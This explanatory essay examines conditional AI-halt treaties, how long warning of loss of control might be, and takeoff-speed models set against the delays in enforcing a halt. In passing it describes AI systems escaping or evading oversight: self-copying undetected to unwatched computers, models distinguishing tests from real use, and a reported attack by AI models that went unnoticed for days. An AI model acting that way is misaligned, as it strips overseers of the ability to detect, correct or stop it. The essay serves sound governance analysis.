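# Warning time before AI loss of control and the delays in bringing a treaty halt into effect

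## What a conditional halt is and why its timing matters

A conditional halt treaty requires governments to stop dangerous AI training, but only once a stated condition is met. In the proposals discussed here, the condition is that developers have come too close to building AI that people cannot control. Companies may keep training larger models until then, after which each member government is obligated to the others to stop dangerous training on its own territory.

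A conditional halt is appealing because governments that would refuse to give up advanced AI today might promise to give it up later, if it turns out to be as dangerous as some researchers fear. Its weakness is that the danger may grow in the time it takes for someone to spot it, officials to agree that it exists, and companies to shut down their training runs. A halt that takes two years to put into effect is worth very little if the first good evidence comes one year before it is too late.

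### Loss of control, frontier training and takeoff

*Loss of control* means a situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. This definition follows the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts. They judged that current systems lacked the abilities to cause such a situation but were getting better at relevant ones, such as working autonomously. Their evidence dates from before December 2025, so it doesn't cover the AI hacking incidents of summer 2026.

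*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts a harsher version from the same experts, in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Stopping further training can help only while control can still be regained. The *point of no return* is the moment after which people can no longer meaningfully reduce the risk. It may come before any visible takeover, for instance if a system has copied itself undetected to computers that nobody is watching.

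Others define loss of control more broadly. The EU's Code of Practice, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. That could be a brief incident involving a single model. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares definitions from several expert bodies and finds no common one. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that, on the broadest reading, a chatbot that gets round one of its guardrails already counts. The choice of definition matters because a treaty has to state its condition, and events could satisfy the EU's definition long before they satisfied the Safety Report's.

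*Frontier training* is the process of developing the most capable general-purpose models. Developers feed a neural network very large amounts of data, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal weights, often billions of them, each time the network makes a mistake. Further training, known as post-training, then improves the model's skills and shapes its behaviour. A leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the Safety Report, and these costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. The expense helps make a halt conceivable, because the money goes largely into specialised chips, and inspectors can find and count large collections of chips.

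But developers now get more of their gains from post-training and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. A halt that covered only the first big training run would miss some of the danger. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want a halt that can reach post-training and deployment too. (They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk from AI.)

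*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. The worry is a feedback loop in which AI systems that can do AI research build better successors, which do the research faster still. Some call the result an intelligence explosion. Governments would have time to observe and debate a takeoff that lasts a decade, but if it lasts a few weeks, even a good alarm leaves them almost no time, and most of what they need for a halt has to exist already.

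### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty in an essay in Time in late 2024. Signatories, which should include at least the United States and China, would agree to halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders "once we get too close to loss of control". The idea builds on the "if-then commitments" that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others had recommended in *Science* earlier that year, which are promises that take effect if someone finds a specified dangerous capability in a frontier system.

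The Observatory would let the AI safety institutes decide how close is too close. These public bodies, which several countries have set up to test advanced models, know how to evaluate them and do not belong to the companies they would judge. Systems for a single task, such as climate modelling, would carry on as before. So would more general systems, if a developer could show a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% per year.

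*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) develops the idea into a list of provisions, starting with a compute threshold. Compute here means the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers of models above the threshold would face audits. The paper leaves the choice of threshold to the safety institutes. The earlier treaty proposals it reviews have starting thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousand-fold difference.

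Above the line, safety institutes or other public bodies would test each model at intervals during its development, with at least partial access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors could check the company's security and its risk management. Cloud companies would report how much compute their customers use, and inspectors could visit sites. If the institutes then determine that a model poses an unacceptable risk, whether from loss of control, some other malfunction or malicious use, the states that have joined must make sure that its development pauses. So the institutes make the finding and the governments owe the halt. (The paper's abstract gives the institutes themselves authority to pause development, but its recommendations leave enforcement to states.)

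Several things remain unsettled, and most of them bear on speed:

- The essay would stop *any* potentially unsafe training, while the paper would pause the model that failed. Under the paper's rule, a rival's model of about the same ability could train on until its own audit came round.
- According to the paper, institutes "should be convinced" that a model's risk is acceptable, yet the pause follows only if they determine that it is unacceptable. Suppose the tests are inconclusive. If doubt is enough to stop training, the finding takes almost no time. If the institutes must prove danger, it could take very long.
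- Nobody can yet show a risk as low as 0.002% per year. The UK institute has itself warned that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, and the Safety Report adds that models now more often tell a test from real use.
- The essay counts China among the countries with a safety institute. Scholefield and colleagues found no official national one there, only five bodies that between them did similar work.

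The Observatory warns in its essay that another breakthrough on the scale of the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, might allow human-level AI after a few months of training. It concludes that the legal framework has to be in place before then. Taken at face value, this rules out negotiating the treaty after the alarm. Scholefield and colleagues also write that people may respond only to concrete harm, and that some of the researchers they review doubt that states can negotiate and ratify any such agreement soon.

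In its post announcing the paper, the Existential Risk Observatory also limits the proposal's scope by leaving out gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence bit by bit with no single moment of takeover. That seems right for this kind of treaty, since a conditional halt needs a detectable event to trigger it. Others would restrict training without waiting for a trigger, as in MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

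### From the first sign to stopped training

Suppose that governments have prepared nothing. Seven steps then lie between the first sign of danger and the end of dangerous training.

1. *Detection.* A company, an outside tester or an intelligence service notices a sign of danger and passes it on.
2. *Official finding.* The safety institutes conclude that the treaty's condition holds. This finding is the *trigger*.
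3. *Treaty in force.* States negotiate and sign the treaty. They then ratify it, which means that they formally consent to be bound, and wait for the date on which it starts to bind them.
4. *Statute.* Legislatures turn the treaty duty into law that binds companies, since a treaty by itself mostly binds states.
5. *Agency rule.* A regulator settles the details, such as which training runs count and what companies must report.
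6. *Order.* The regulator tells particular companies to stop.
7. *Compliance.* The companies stop, and inspectors confirm that they have.

Steps 3 to 5 can come before step 1. If a treaty is already in force, with a statute and rules behind it, only the order and compliance remain after the trigger. Otherwise, the institutes' finding has no legal force when they make it, and governments must do all the negotiating and legislating afterward. According to the Safety Report, the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Barnett and Scher call a halt mechanism prepared in advance an "Off Switch" and want governments to build one.

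### The margin

Some notation makes the problem easier to state.

- *W*, the warning time, runs from the first sign that could justify a halt to the point after which a halt no longer helps.
- *D* runs from that same first sign to the trigger.
- *A*, the activation lag, runs from the trigger to the moment dangerous training has stopped.
- *M*, the margin, is whatever time remains.

M = W − (D + A)

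With a positive margin, training stops with time to spare. With a negative one, the halt comes too late.

In a hypothetical case, a respected group publishes a forecast of danger in month 0. In month 18 a model crosses a capability threshold, such as being able to do most of an AI researcher's job. A serious incident occurs in month 27, and the point of no return comes in month 36. Governments need 12 months from the trigger to stop the training. The institutes need six months to reach a finding from a forecast or a test result alone, but only three after an incident, because an incident is harder to dispute.

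| Where the clock starts | Month | W | D | A | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0 | 36 | 6 | 12 | +18 |
| Capability threshold | 18 | 18 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| Incident | 27 | 9 | 3 | 12 | −6 |
| Official finding after the incident | 30 | 6 | 0 | 12 | −6 |

The AI develops in the same way in every row. The first three rows differ only in the evidence the institutes act on, which is enough to change the halt from 18 months early to six months late. Even if the institutes work twice as fast after the incident, the halt still comes too late.

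The last two rows describe the same history. Moving the start from the incident to the finding shortens both W and D by three months, so the margin doesn't change. The margin will be wrong, however, if W and D are measured from different starting points. For example, subtracting the 15 months of delay after the incident from the 36 months of warning after the forecast gives a margin of 21 months, even though the halt actually arrives six months late.

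It doesn't follow that institutes should act on forecasts, which are often wrong. Stopping a valuable technology on a false alarm would be expensive and might discredit the next alarm. The Safety Report calls this the "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early may adopt useless or harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The formula can't determine how much evidence is enough, but it does give the number of months of warning lost by waiting for more.

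The margin also changes over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) makes a related calculation for two rival countries that both pause AI development. If the country that is behind secretly continues, the leader has to respond to the alarm before its rival catches up. In the paper's calibrated model, the rival needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two, because compute keeps growing. A leader that needed nine months to respond would be fast enough at the start but slightly too slow a year later. These figures are model outputs, not measurements, but the same mechanism seems likely to affect W.

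### Why some authors quote months and others years

People who disagree about warning time often disagree about AI, but they also count from different events, so they can give different answers while expecting the same future. A forecaster may count from today, or from the first published warning, and get many years. Someone interested in takeoff may count from the first system that can do human-level AI research, which is much closer to loss of control.

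Warning time starts even later if it is counted from an incident. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a hypothetical story in which countries shut down a dangerous AI system, treat the episode as a "warning shot", and only then agree to restrict training. Counting from that episode leaves out the years of research and argument before it. The count is shorter still if it starts when the incident is discovered rather than when it begins. According to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, OpenAI models attacked the technology firm Hugging Face in July 2026 for days before anyone knew, and a count from discovery would omit those days.

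The choice of where to start counting warning time is harder to notice when the signs come in degrees. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out graded warning levels and expects loss of control to emerge gradually in most cases. At level 5, the highest, control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised and corrective measures no longer work. An author could honestly report a long warning by counting from the lowest levels, but would have to report roughly none if counting from level 5, because a halt could do very little by then.

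The same person may give both kinds of number. Common Dreams reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, told CNN that the danger could rise sharply as soon as 2027 or 2028, when AI systems become able to do AI research themselves. He later told Fox News that some AI researchers say this transition might happen "in six months". The first figure is a calendar date for a capability. The second could mean that the transition is six months away or that it lasts six months. Only the latter meaning gives any indication of how much warning there would be once the transition had begun.

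Estimates of W also differ in where they end. Some run to a visible takeover and others to the point of no return, which may come earlier. If it does, an estimate that runs to the takeover overstates W by the time between the two, because a halt after the point of no return would no longer help.

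## Estimates that leave days to about two years

Nearly all of the shortest estimates of warning time depend on the feedback loop behind a fast takeoff. The number of skilled people currently limits the pace of AI research, but if AI systems did all of the research, each improvement to them would also speed up further research. Better software would have this effect soonest, because a company can use a new model for research almost as soon as it exists, while better chips need factories that take years to build.

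But researchers find the easy ideas first, so each further step takes more work. Whether progress speeds up or peters out depends on which effect is stronger.

### The condition for acceleration

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, put the two effects into one equation. Their paper appeared in September 2026 and has 22 authors, among them Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Let Q be the quality of AI software and L the amount of research labour. Then the rate of progress is

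dQ/dt = Q^(1−β) × L^λ

Here λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, L rises in proportion to Q, since software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The growth rate of Q is then

(1/Q) × dQ/dt = c × Q^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. Growth speeds up as Q rises only if λ is larger than β, which means

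r = λ/β > 1

Progress accelerates only if each doubling of research input yields more than one doubling of software quality (r > 1). At r = 1 progress continues at a steady rate, and below 1 it slows.

Chan and colleagues average the central estimates that the researchers Ho and Whitfill made for three subfields of AI, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. They start from today's pace, at which software improvements double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. These values put the loop on the fast side of the line, and each doubling takes 2^(−0.39), or 76%, as long as the one before. If λ were 0.81 and everything else stayed the same, r would be 0.8, which would put the loop on the slow side, and each doubling would take 15% longer than the last.

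| Doubling of software quality | Months if r = 1.39 | Months if r = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| Third | 2.6 | 5.9 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 7.8 |
| Ninth | 0.5 | 13.6 |
| All nine together | 17 | 75 |

After nine doublings, the first loop runs more than ten times as fast as it did at the start, so progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks. The second loop has slowed to less than a third of its original speed.

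In the fast column, the first four doublings take more than 12 of the 17 months, and the last five take less than five months. This is a problem for a conditional treaty, because a safety institute that waited until it was sure progress was accelerating would use up most of the slow part.

### Yudkowsky's case for weeks or hours

The mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, but the view that it could be over in days comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), he argued that self-improvement would probably jump around the time AI became able to do AI theory. He counted a rise in ability as fast if it took "weeks or hours rather than years or decades".

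Yudkowsky's reasoning was partly mathematical. A fixed investment earns the same sum every year, while one whose returns are reinvested grows exponentially. An AI that improves its own ability to make improvements adds further layers of reinvestment. Yudkowsky thought that such a process should either die out quickly or accelerate sharply, and that progress would be gradual only if returns diminished in a very exact way. People have accumulated knowledge and tools for thousands of years, but with much the same brains, so they have never had this kind of loop.

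Growth would stay steady only if r were exactly 1, but an r slightly above 1 produces an acceleration that takes a very long time to matter. If λ − β were 0.05 instead of 0.39, progress would need about ten years to become ten times faster. So a slow takeoff doesn't require a coincidence, and Yudkowsky's argument that the loop would accelerate doesn't establish how fast. One reader objected under the essay that a self-improving system's complexity might grow faster than its ability to understand itself, which corresponds to an r below 1. Neither Yudkowsky nor the reader had a measurement that could settle the question.

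### Forethought's estimate of months

Eth and Davidson (2025) later tried to supply the measurements in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. They count time from the point when AI can do every task in AI research, and they hold the supply of chips constant to find out whether better software alone could sustain the loop of AI improving AI.

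The first part of their argument doesn't depend on r. Once AI can do the research, a developer can run far more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers, so progress speeds up at once. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens (fragments of words) per day, and a model uses about 500,000 of them on a task that takes a person a working day. That works out to 20 million researchers, which they widen to between 2 million and 200 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's. The 17-month calculation leaves out any initial jump in speed, because its first doubling takes as long as a doubling does now. If the jump is real, 17 months may be too long even if r is right.

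For the second part, Eth and Davidson compare the speed of software progress with the growth in research effort behind it. The efficiency of training image-recognition systems doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. The doubling time was about 8 months for language models, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 14, and 25 days for a system that played the video game Dota. An informal analysis found that the cost of running language models halved every 3.6 months, though some of that came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson settle on a doubling time of about six months for language models. They conclude that software has probably improved fast enough relative to research effort for r to exceed 1. In that case, the first fully automated researchers could produce dramatically more advanced AI within months, though the paper gives no median estimate of how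 many.

The warning time varies as widely as these measurements, because the length of the whole loop is proportional to the length of its first doubling. If the first doubling takes six months, the estimate rises from 17 months to 23. If it takes eight months, the estimate rises to 30, which is outside the range this view is known for.

Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated the explosion's size in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). One input is how far software can improve before it reaches a limit, which they estimated by interviewing people about how much more efficient than the human brain an AI could become. In an online discussion of the paper, one of them called these estimates "especially speculative" and accepted that a much wider range would be fair. The wider range would put more probability on really dramatic explosions, so the original range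 probably understates the extreme cases.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) measures takeoff from an earlier milestone, the *automated coder*. At that point, a developer would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The developer may still need people to decide which experiments to run and what the results mean, a skill the project calls research taste. A *superhuman AI researcher* matches the best human at that too, and makes human researchers obsolete. Takeoff ends with superintelligence, a system that outperforms the best humans on virtually all cognitive tasks by twice as much as they outperform the median professional.

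Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the model, published his results in December 2025. With his settings, the model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence follows the automated coder within a year and a 43% chance that it follows within three, so the model's median is longer than three years. Lifland raises these chances to 30% and 60% because he thinks the model leaves out things that would speed up the later stages, such as AI improving the design and production of chips. His own median is therefore between one and three years, though he still gives a 40% chance that superintelligence takes longer than three.

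In April 2025, the same group had published a faster forecast, *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research automates itself within a few years. In that scenario's takeoff model, each doubling of research speed took about 70% as long as the last, close to the 76% in Chan and colleagues' example. In the newer model's median case, with gains from research taste alone, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. Doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they shrink at least as fast as in the older model. Many of the other simulations still reach superintelligence because the newer model also lets the developer's supply of chips grow.

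The forecasters best known for predicting a fast takeoff had moved toward a slower one by the end of 2025, and a correction in January 2026 made the predicted takeoff slower still. Their new model still gives a 38% chance of a takeoff as fast as the old model's median. Most of the change came from a new way of estimating how quickly AI acquires research taste, based on how fast AI systems have moved through the human range on other measures.

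Among the model's simulations that reach a superhuman coder (a more demanding milestone from *AI 2027*) in 2027, 35% have doublings that shrink faster than in the older model, compared with 17% of all simulations. If this is right, governments would get the shortest warnings in the futures where they have had the fewest years to prepare. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, is unsure. He thinks a takeoff that starts late might be extremely fast, because many more chips would have accumulated by then. He also trusts the model less on takeoff than on the date of automation.

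### Ord's result and the claim of days

The equation at the start of this section implicitly assumes that feedback is continuous, so that even the smallest improvement immediately starts producing further improvements. This assumption makes "days" seem more plausible than it should. If we continue the fast column of the table, the twentieth doubling takes less than a day, and the equation reaches infinity by about month 19. Chan and colleagues don't believe growth will become infinite, but anyone who trusts the curve for most of its rise will expect the last part to take days or hours.

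The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, asks what happens if going around the loop takes time. Someone or something has to find an improvement, build it into a system and put that system to work. Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time*. Write T₁ for the first loop, T₂ for the second and so on. He proves that growth can be *singular*, meaning that it passes every finite level before some fixed date, only if the infinite sum

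T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …

has a finite total. The gains from the loops must also add up without limit, but they can be small.

In a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff, the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes half a year, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also approach zero, but too slowly to produce a singularity, because their sum has no limit. If every generation takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit in before any given date, so no gain per generation, however large, can produce one. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* by adding a fixed delay to Chan and colleagues' equation, which removes the infinity.

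Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some improvement loops can take only seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting its own scaffolding (the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions). But such loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better, and Ord expects them to run out of improvements if the model stays the same. A better method for the main training run takes months to show results, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making process could take decades.

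This also casts some doubt on the 17-month figure. According to Chan and colleagues, training runs can now last three months or more. The last four doublings in their example take just over three months in total. To keep that pace, developers would have to get a sixteenfold improvement from one training run, make training much faster, or find most of their gains without a new run. Chan and colleagues mention ways to do the last two, but say it's unclear how far these can go.

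However, Ord's theorem doesn't set a minimum length for a takeoff. If each loop lasts one month and adds the square of the current ability, an ability of 2 grows to 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. The fourth month alone multiplies ability about 1,800 times, even though this growth isn't singular. Ord also stresses that a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would bring a decade of progress each year and many of the same dangers.

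Besides a steeply rising curve, a forecast of days from the start of full automation therefore requires either a loop that runs in hours and improves the whole system, or a single loop with an enormous gain. None of the models above contains a measurement of either, so a span of days seems possible at the extreme but not reasonable as a central estimate. It is more plausible if the count starts late in the takeoff, after most of the doublings have happened.

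### What the estimates measure

| Estimate | Start | End | Central value | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | AI can do AI theory | AI far more capable | Weeks or hours | None given |
| Eth and Davidson | Full automation of AI research | Dramatically more advanced AI | Within months | None given |
| AI Futures Project, model output | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Over 3 years | 26% under 1 year, 43% under 3 |
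| AI Futures Project, Lifland's own view | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 1 to 3 years | 30% under 1 year, 60% under 3 |
| Chan and colleagues | Full automation of AI research | Progress ten times faster | About 17 months | None given for the duration |

None of these estimates ends at the point of no return, which could come well before superintelligence or some time after progress becomes ten times faster. They also start at different points. The AI Futures Project's estimate is longer partly because it starts with an automated coder, which may arrive long before AI can run a whole research programme. The five rows are not independent, because Eth and Davidson co-wrote the September 2026 paper, which uses the same basic model as their own work.

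The 17 months come from empirical estimates of the current speed of software progress and of λ and β. The estimates of λ and β are much less certain. Ho and Whitfill's central values for r run from 1.2 to 1.9 across the three subfields, with 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three intervals include values at which progress would fade. If λ − β is twice as large as Chan and colleagues assume, progress becomes ten times faster in under ten months, and if it is half as large, this takes 32 months.

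Estimates of r could be too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting published authors, which could bias r in either direction. Their data come from years in which developers' compute grew very quickly, so some of the progress they credit to research may have come from more chips, which would make r too high. Most estimates also ignore gains from post-training, which would make r too low.

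The calculation also leaves out several possible sources of delay, mostly because nobody has good data on them. If the experiments developers use to test new ideas have to grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that software alone can't produce an explosion. Chan and colleagues say it's unclear whether experiments have to grow this way. They have no empirical data on which research tasks will resist automation, and no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training runs would delay progress. They also accept that AI doesn't yet contribute enough to research to start an explosion, although they think newer systems are getting close.

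The AI Futures Project includes some of these frictions but relies on more guesswork. Only some of its parameters come from data, and its forecasters call the rest intuitive guesses. To estimate when the automated coder arrives, they extend a trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. That trend had steepened since 2024, and Kokotajlo thought it possible, though not likely, that this was the uptick that theory predicts a year or two before task lengths go to infinity. He also feared that METR would have to stop measuring by about 2027, because long tasks are so expensive to build, and that nobody could then tell the uptick from ordinary growth. Ord points out that METR's tasks already stop at 16 hours of human work. He suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, which bear directly on how short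 a takeoff could be.

Even with perfect data, an observer would need time to recognise an explosion. Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements an observer must see to tell accelerating progress from steady progress. Suppose each improvement raises software quality by 5% and the observer accepts a 5% chance of being wrong. With the λ and β used above, their formula gives about 45 improvements. By then, well over half of the expected time until the equation reaches infinity has passed. This observer sees every improvement as it arrives and knows the starting rate exactly, whereas a safety institute would see model releases and whatever companies chose or had to report.

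Li and colleagues offer their numbers as illustrations, not as forecasts of real AI development. In their model, uncertainty about the date shrinks only in proportion to the time remaining, even for someone who knows every parameter. An institute with a month left on average would be as unsure, relative to that month, as one with a year left would be relative to that year.

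## Estimates that leave several years or more

People who expect a longer warning mostly accept that AI will speed up AI research. But they think weaker systems will transform the economy and cause visible trouble first, and that a shortage of chips, data or human judgement will slow the later stages.

### Christiano's case for a slow takeoff

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will probably build the worse version first. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would still transform the world, producing almost as fast economic growth and almost as much military power. So the world would already have been through most of the upheaval by the time anyone could build the most dangerous system.

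Critics point out that humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, yet only humans built a technological civilisation, so a modest improvement can apparently make an enormous difference. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for general intelligence, whereas AI developers make every system as useful as they can, which leaves fewer large gains for a later system to make all at once. A missing insight could still produce a jump, which is what the Existential Risk Observatory fears. But Christiano knew of no new algorithm that had brought a sudden hundredfold speed-up with much economic impact, and said that even one example would make him more sympathetic to the fast view.

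According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano predicted that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. This prediction can be tested against economic statistics. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

A doubling in four years means average growth of 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% in recent decades. It could still give less than four years of usable warning, because output also doubles if it grows by 5%, 10%, 25% and 39% in successive years. The first year's 5% would look like a good year, and by the time anyone had measured the second year's 10%, only two years of the interval would remain. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that Tom Davidson dislikes the term "slow takeoff" partly because AI would shorten the late stages far more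 than the early ones, so a "slow" takeoff can still be fast.

### What could hold the loop back

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models AI progress as an economy with several inputs, including researchers, data, and chips for experiments and for training. If a plentiful input can't replace a scarce one, the scarce one limits how fast AI progresses.

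Experiments are an obvious possible bottleneck. By one estimate, OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. A million extra AI researchers would have to share the same chips. They might design better experiments and so need fewer, but the one study that tried to measure how far labour can replace compute was inconclusive.

Better algorithms may also need more chips before they are worth anything. Past improvements have helped large training runs more than small ones. As an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues consider the formula

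C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A is the efficiency of the algorithms and T is training compute. While A is smaller than T, every improvement in the algorithms raises capability. Once A passes T, improvements add nothing until the developer buys more chips. In that world a software-only explosion would soon stall, even with brilliant AI researchers.

Chan and colleagues write that the supply of internet text is also on track to grow too slowly to sustain even today's rate of progress after 2028. Developers can get around this in mathematics and coding, where a model can attempt a problem and a computer can check the answer. Feedback in biology is slower and noisier. Superhuman AI would not necessarily speed up technology in general, because laboratory experiments, supply chains and regulatory approval all take time. Such physical delays protect people more from new weapons or machines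 than from a loop that consists mostly of software.

### METR's simpler model

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) includes some of these bottlenecks. In it, Thomas Kwa cut the AI Futures Model from 33 parameters to eight. He objected that one uncertain parameter in the original could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

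Kwa assumes that AI automates a growing share f of research tasks, but never all of them, and that people have to do the rest. Even if the automated tasks take no time, labour can then speed up by a factor of at most 1/(1 − f). Research also needs compute, so its output is

R = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ

where L is human labour, C is compute, and α and ζ measure how much each contributes. The share f follows an S-shaped curve. It rises with *effective compute*, which is compute multiplied by software efficiency, and the last few percent need very large increases.

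The next table uses the middle of Kwa's range for each parameter. It also keeps effective compute growing at his starting rate of 13-fold a year, with 2.6-fold coming from chips and fivefold from software.

| Share of tasks automated | Speed-up in labour | Gain in research output, same people and chips | Years after the 50% mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2× | 1.2× | 0 |
| 90% | 10× | 1.6× | 2.4 |
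| 99% | 100× | 2.6× | 5.1 |

In this model, a hundredfold speed-up in labour raises research output less than threefold because compute matters much more than labour. The pace changes over time in Kwa's simulations, and the median run passes 99% automation in late 2032. He estimates automation at between 25% and 50% in January 2026, so the rise from that level to 99% takes almost seven years.

Not all of that time might be available for bringing a treaty into effect. In the table, an institute that waited for 90% automation would have less than three years before automation reached 99%. The model also stops where takeoff begins. Kwa says that takeoff could be faster than his model predicts if AI develops superhuman research taste, which he leaves out. Some of the gradualness is also assumed, because he deliberately rules out full automation and progress in his model can't run away unless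 its inputs do.

Even under these assumptions, research output grows 300-fold to 3,000-fold by 2035 in most simulations. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the project and calls his parameter values educated guesses, so the exact year deserves little weight. He is more confident that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

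### Evidence that the loop is still too weak

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each new model must add to research for progress to keep accelerating without extra people or chips. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7.

In their data, algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so a given percentage increase in effort produces about the same percentage increase in efficiency. Multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, each point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

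Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at 9%. In a survey published with the Claude Mythos Preview model, engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit to engineers. A fourfold gain over 16 points comes to 9% per point, whereas meeting the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold gain. They therefore conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though they think the loops are strengthening.

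The true figure may be lower than 9%, because self-reported gains tend to be too high and research needs more than engineers' time. But the gain per point may also have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the first eight points had brought only a 1.1-fold gain, the last eight would have been worth about 17% each, above the threshold.

The threshold is uncertain too. The threefold yearly gain in efficiency comes from a 2024 study of initial training alone. Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate of tenfold for the whole development process. Using that number in their formula lowers the threshold to between 7% and 8%, which 9% would exceed. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to AI coding rose 100-fold in six months. The calculation is a reason to doubt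 that a self-sustaining loop has begun, but an institute can't use it to estimate how far away one is.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model usage and extra credits for computing hardware. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the agents' work as conference reviewers would. The agents' two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

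The agents could do the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem. Nine of the eleven colleagues who made a prediction beforehand had expected them to get stuck. The agents' judgement was much worse. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When automated reviewers criticised the design of their studies, the agents added caveats and continued. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions.

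The test covered two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also don't know how much of frontier development needs open-ended research. If most of it is improving scores that a computer can check, AI could speed up its own development while still writing papers that no conference would accept. Chan and colleagues report that at Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI did with only broad human oversight rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

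### Expert forecasts and interviews

How much warning there will be is a separate question from when advanced AI will arrive, though forecasts of arrival are sometimes mistaken for forecasts of warning time. A system could arrive in 2050 after a takeoff of two weeks, or in 2032 after a run-up of seven years.

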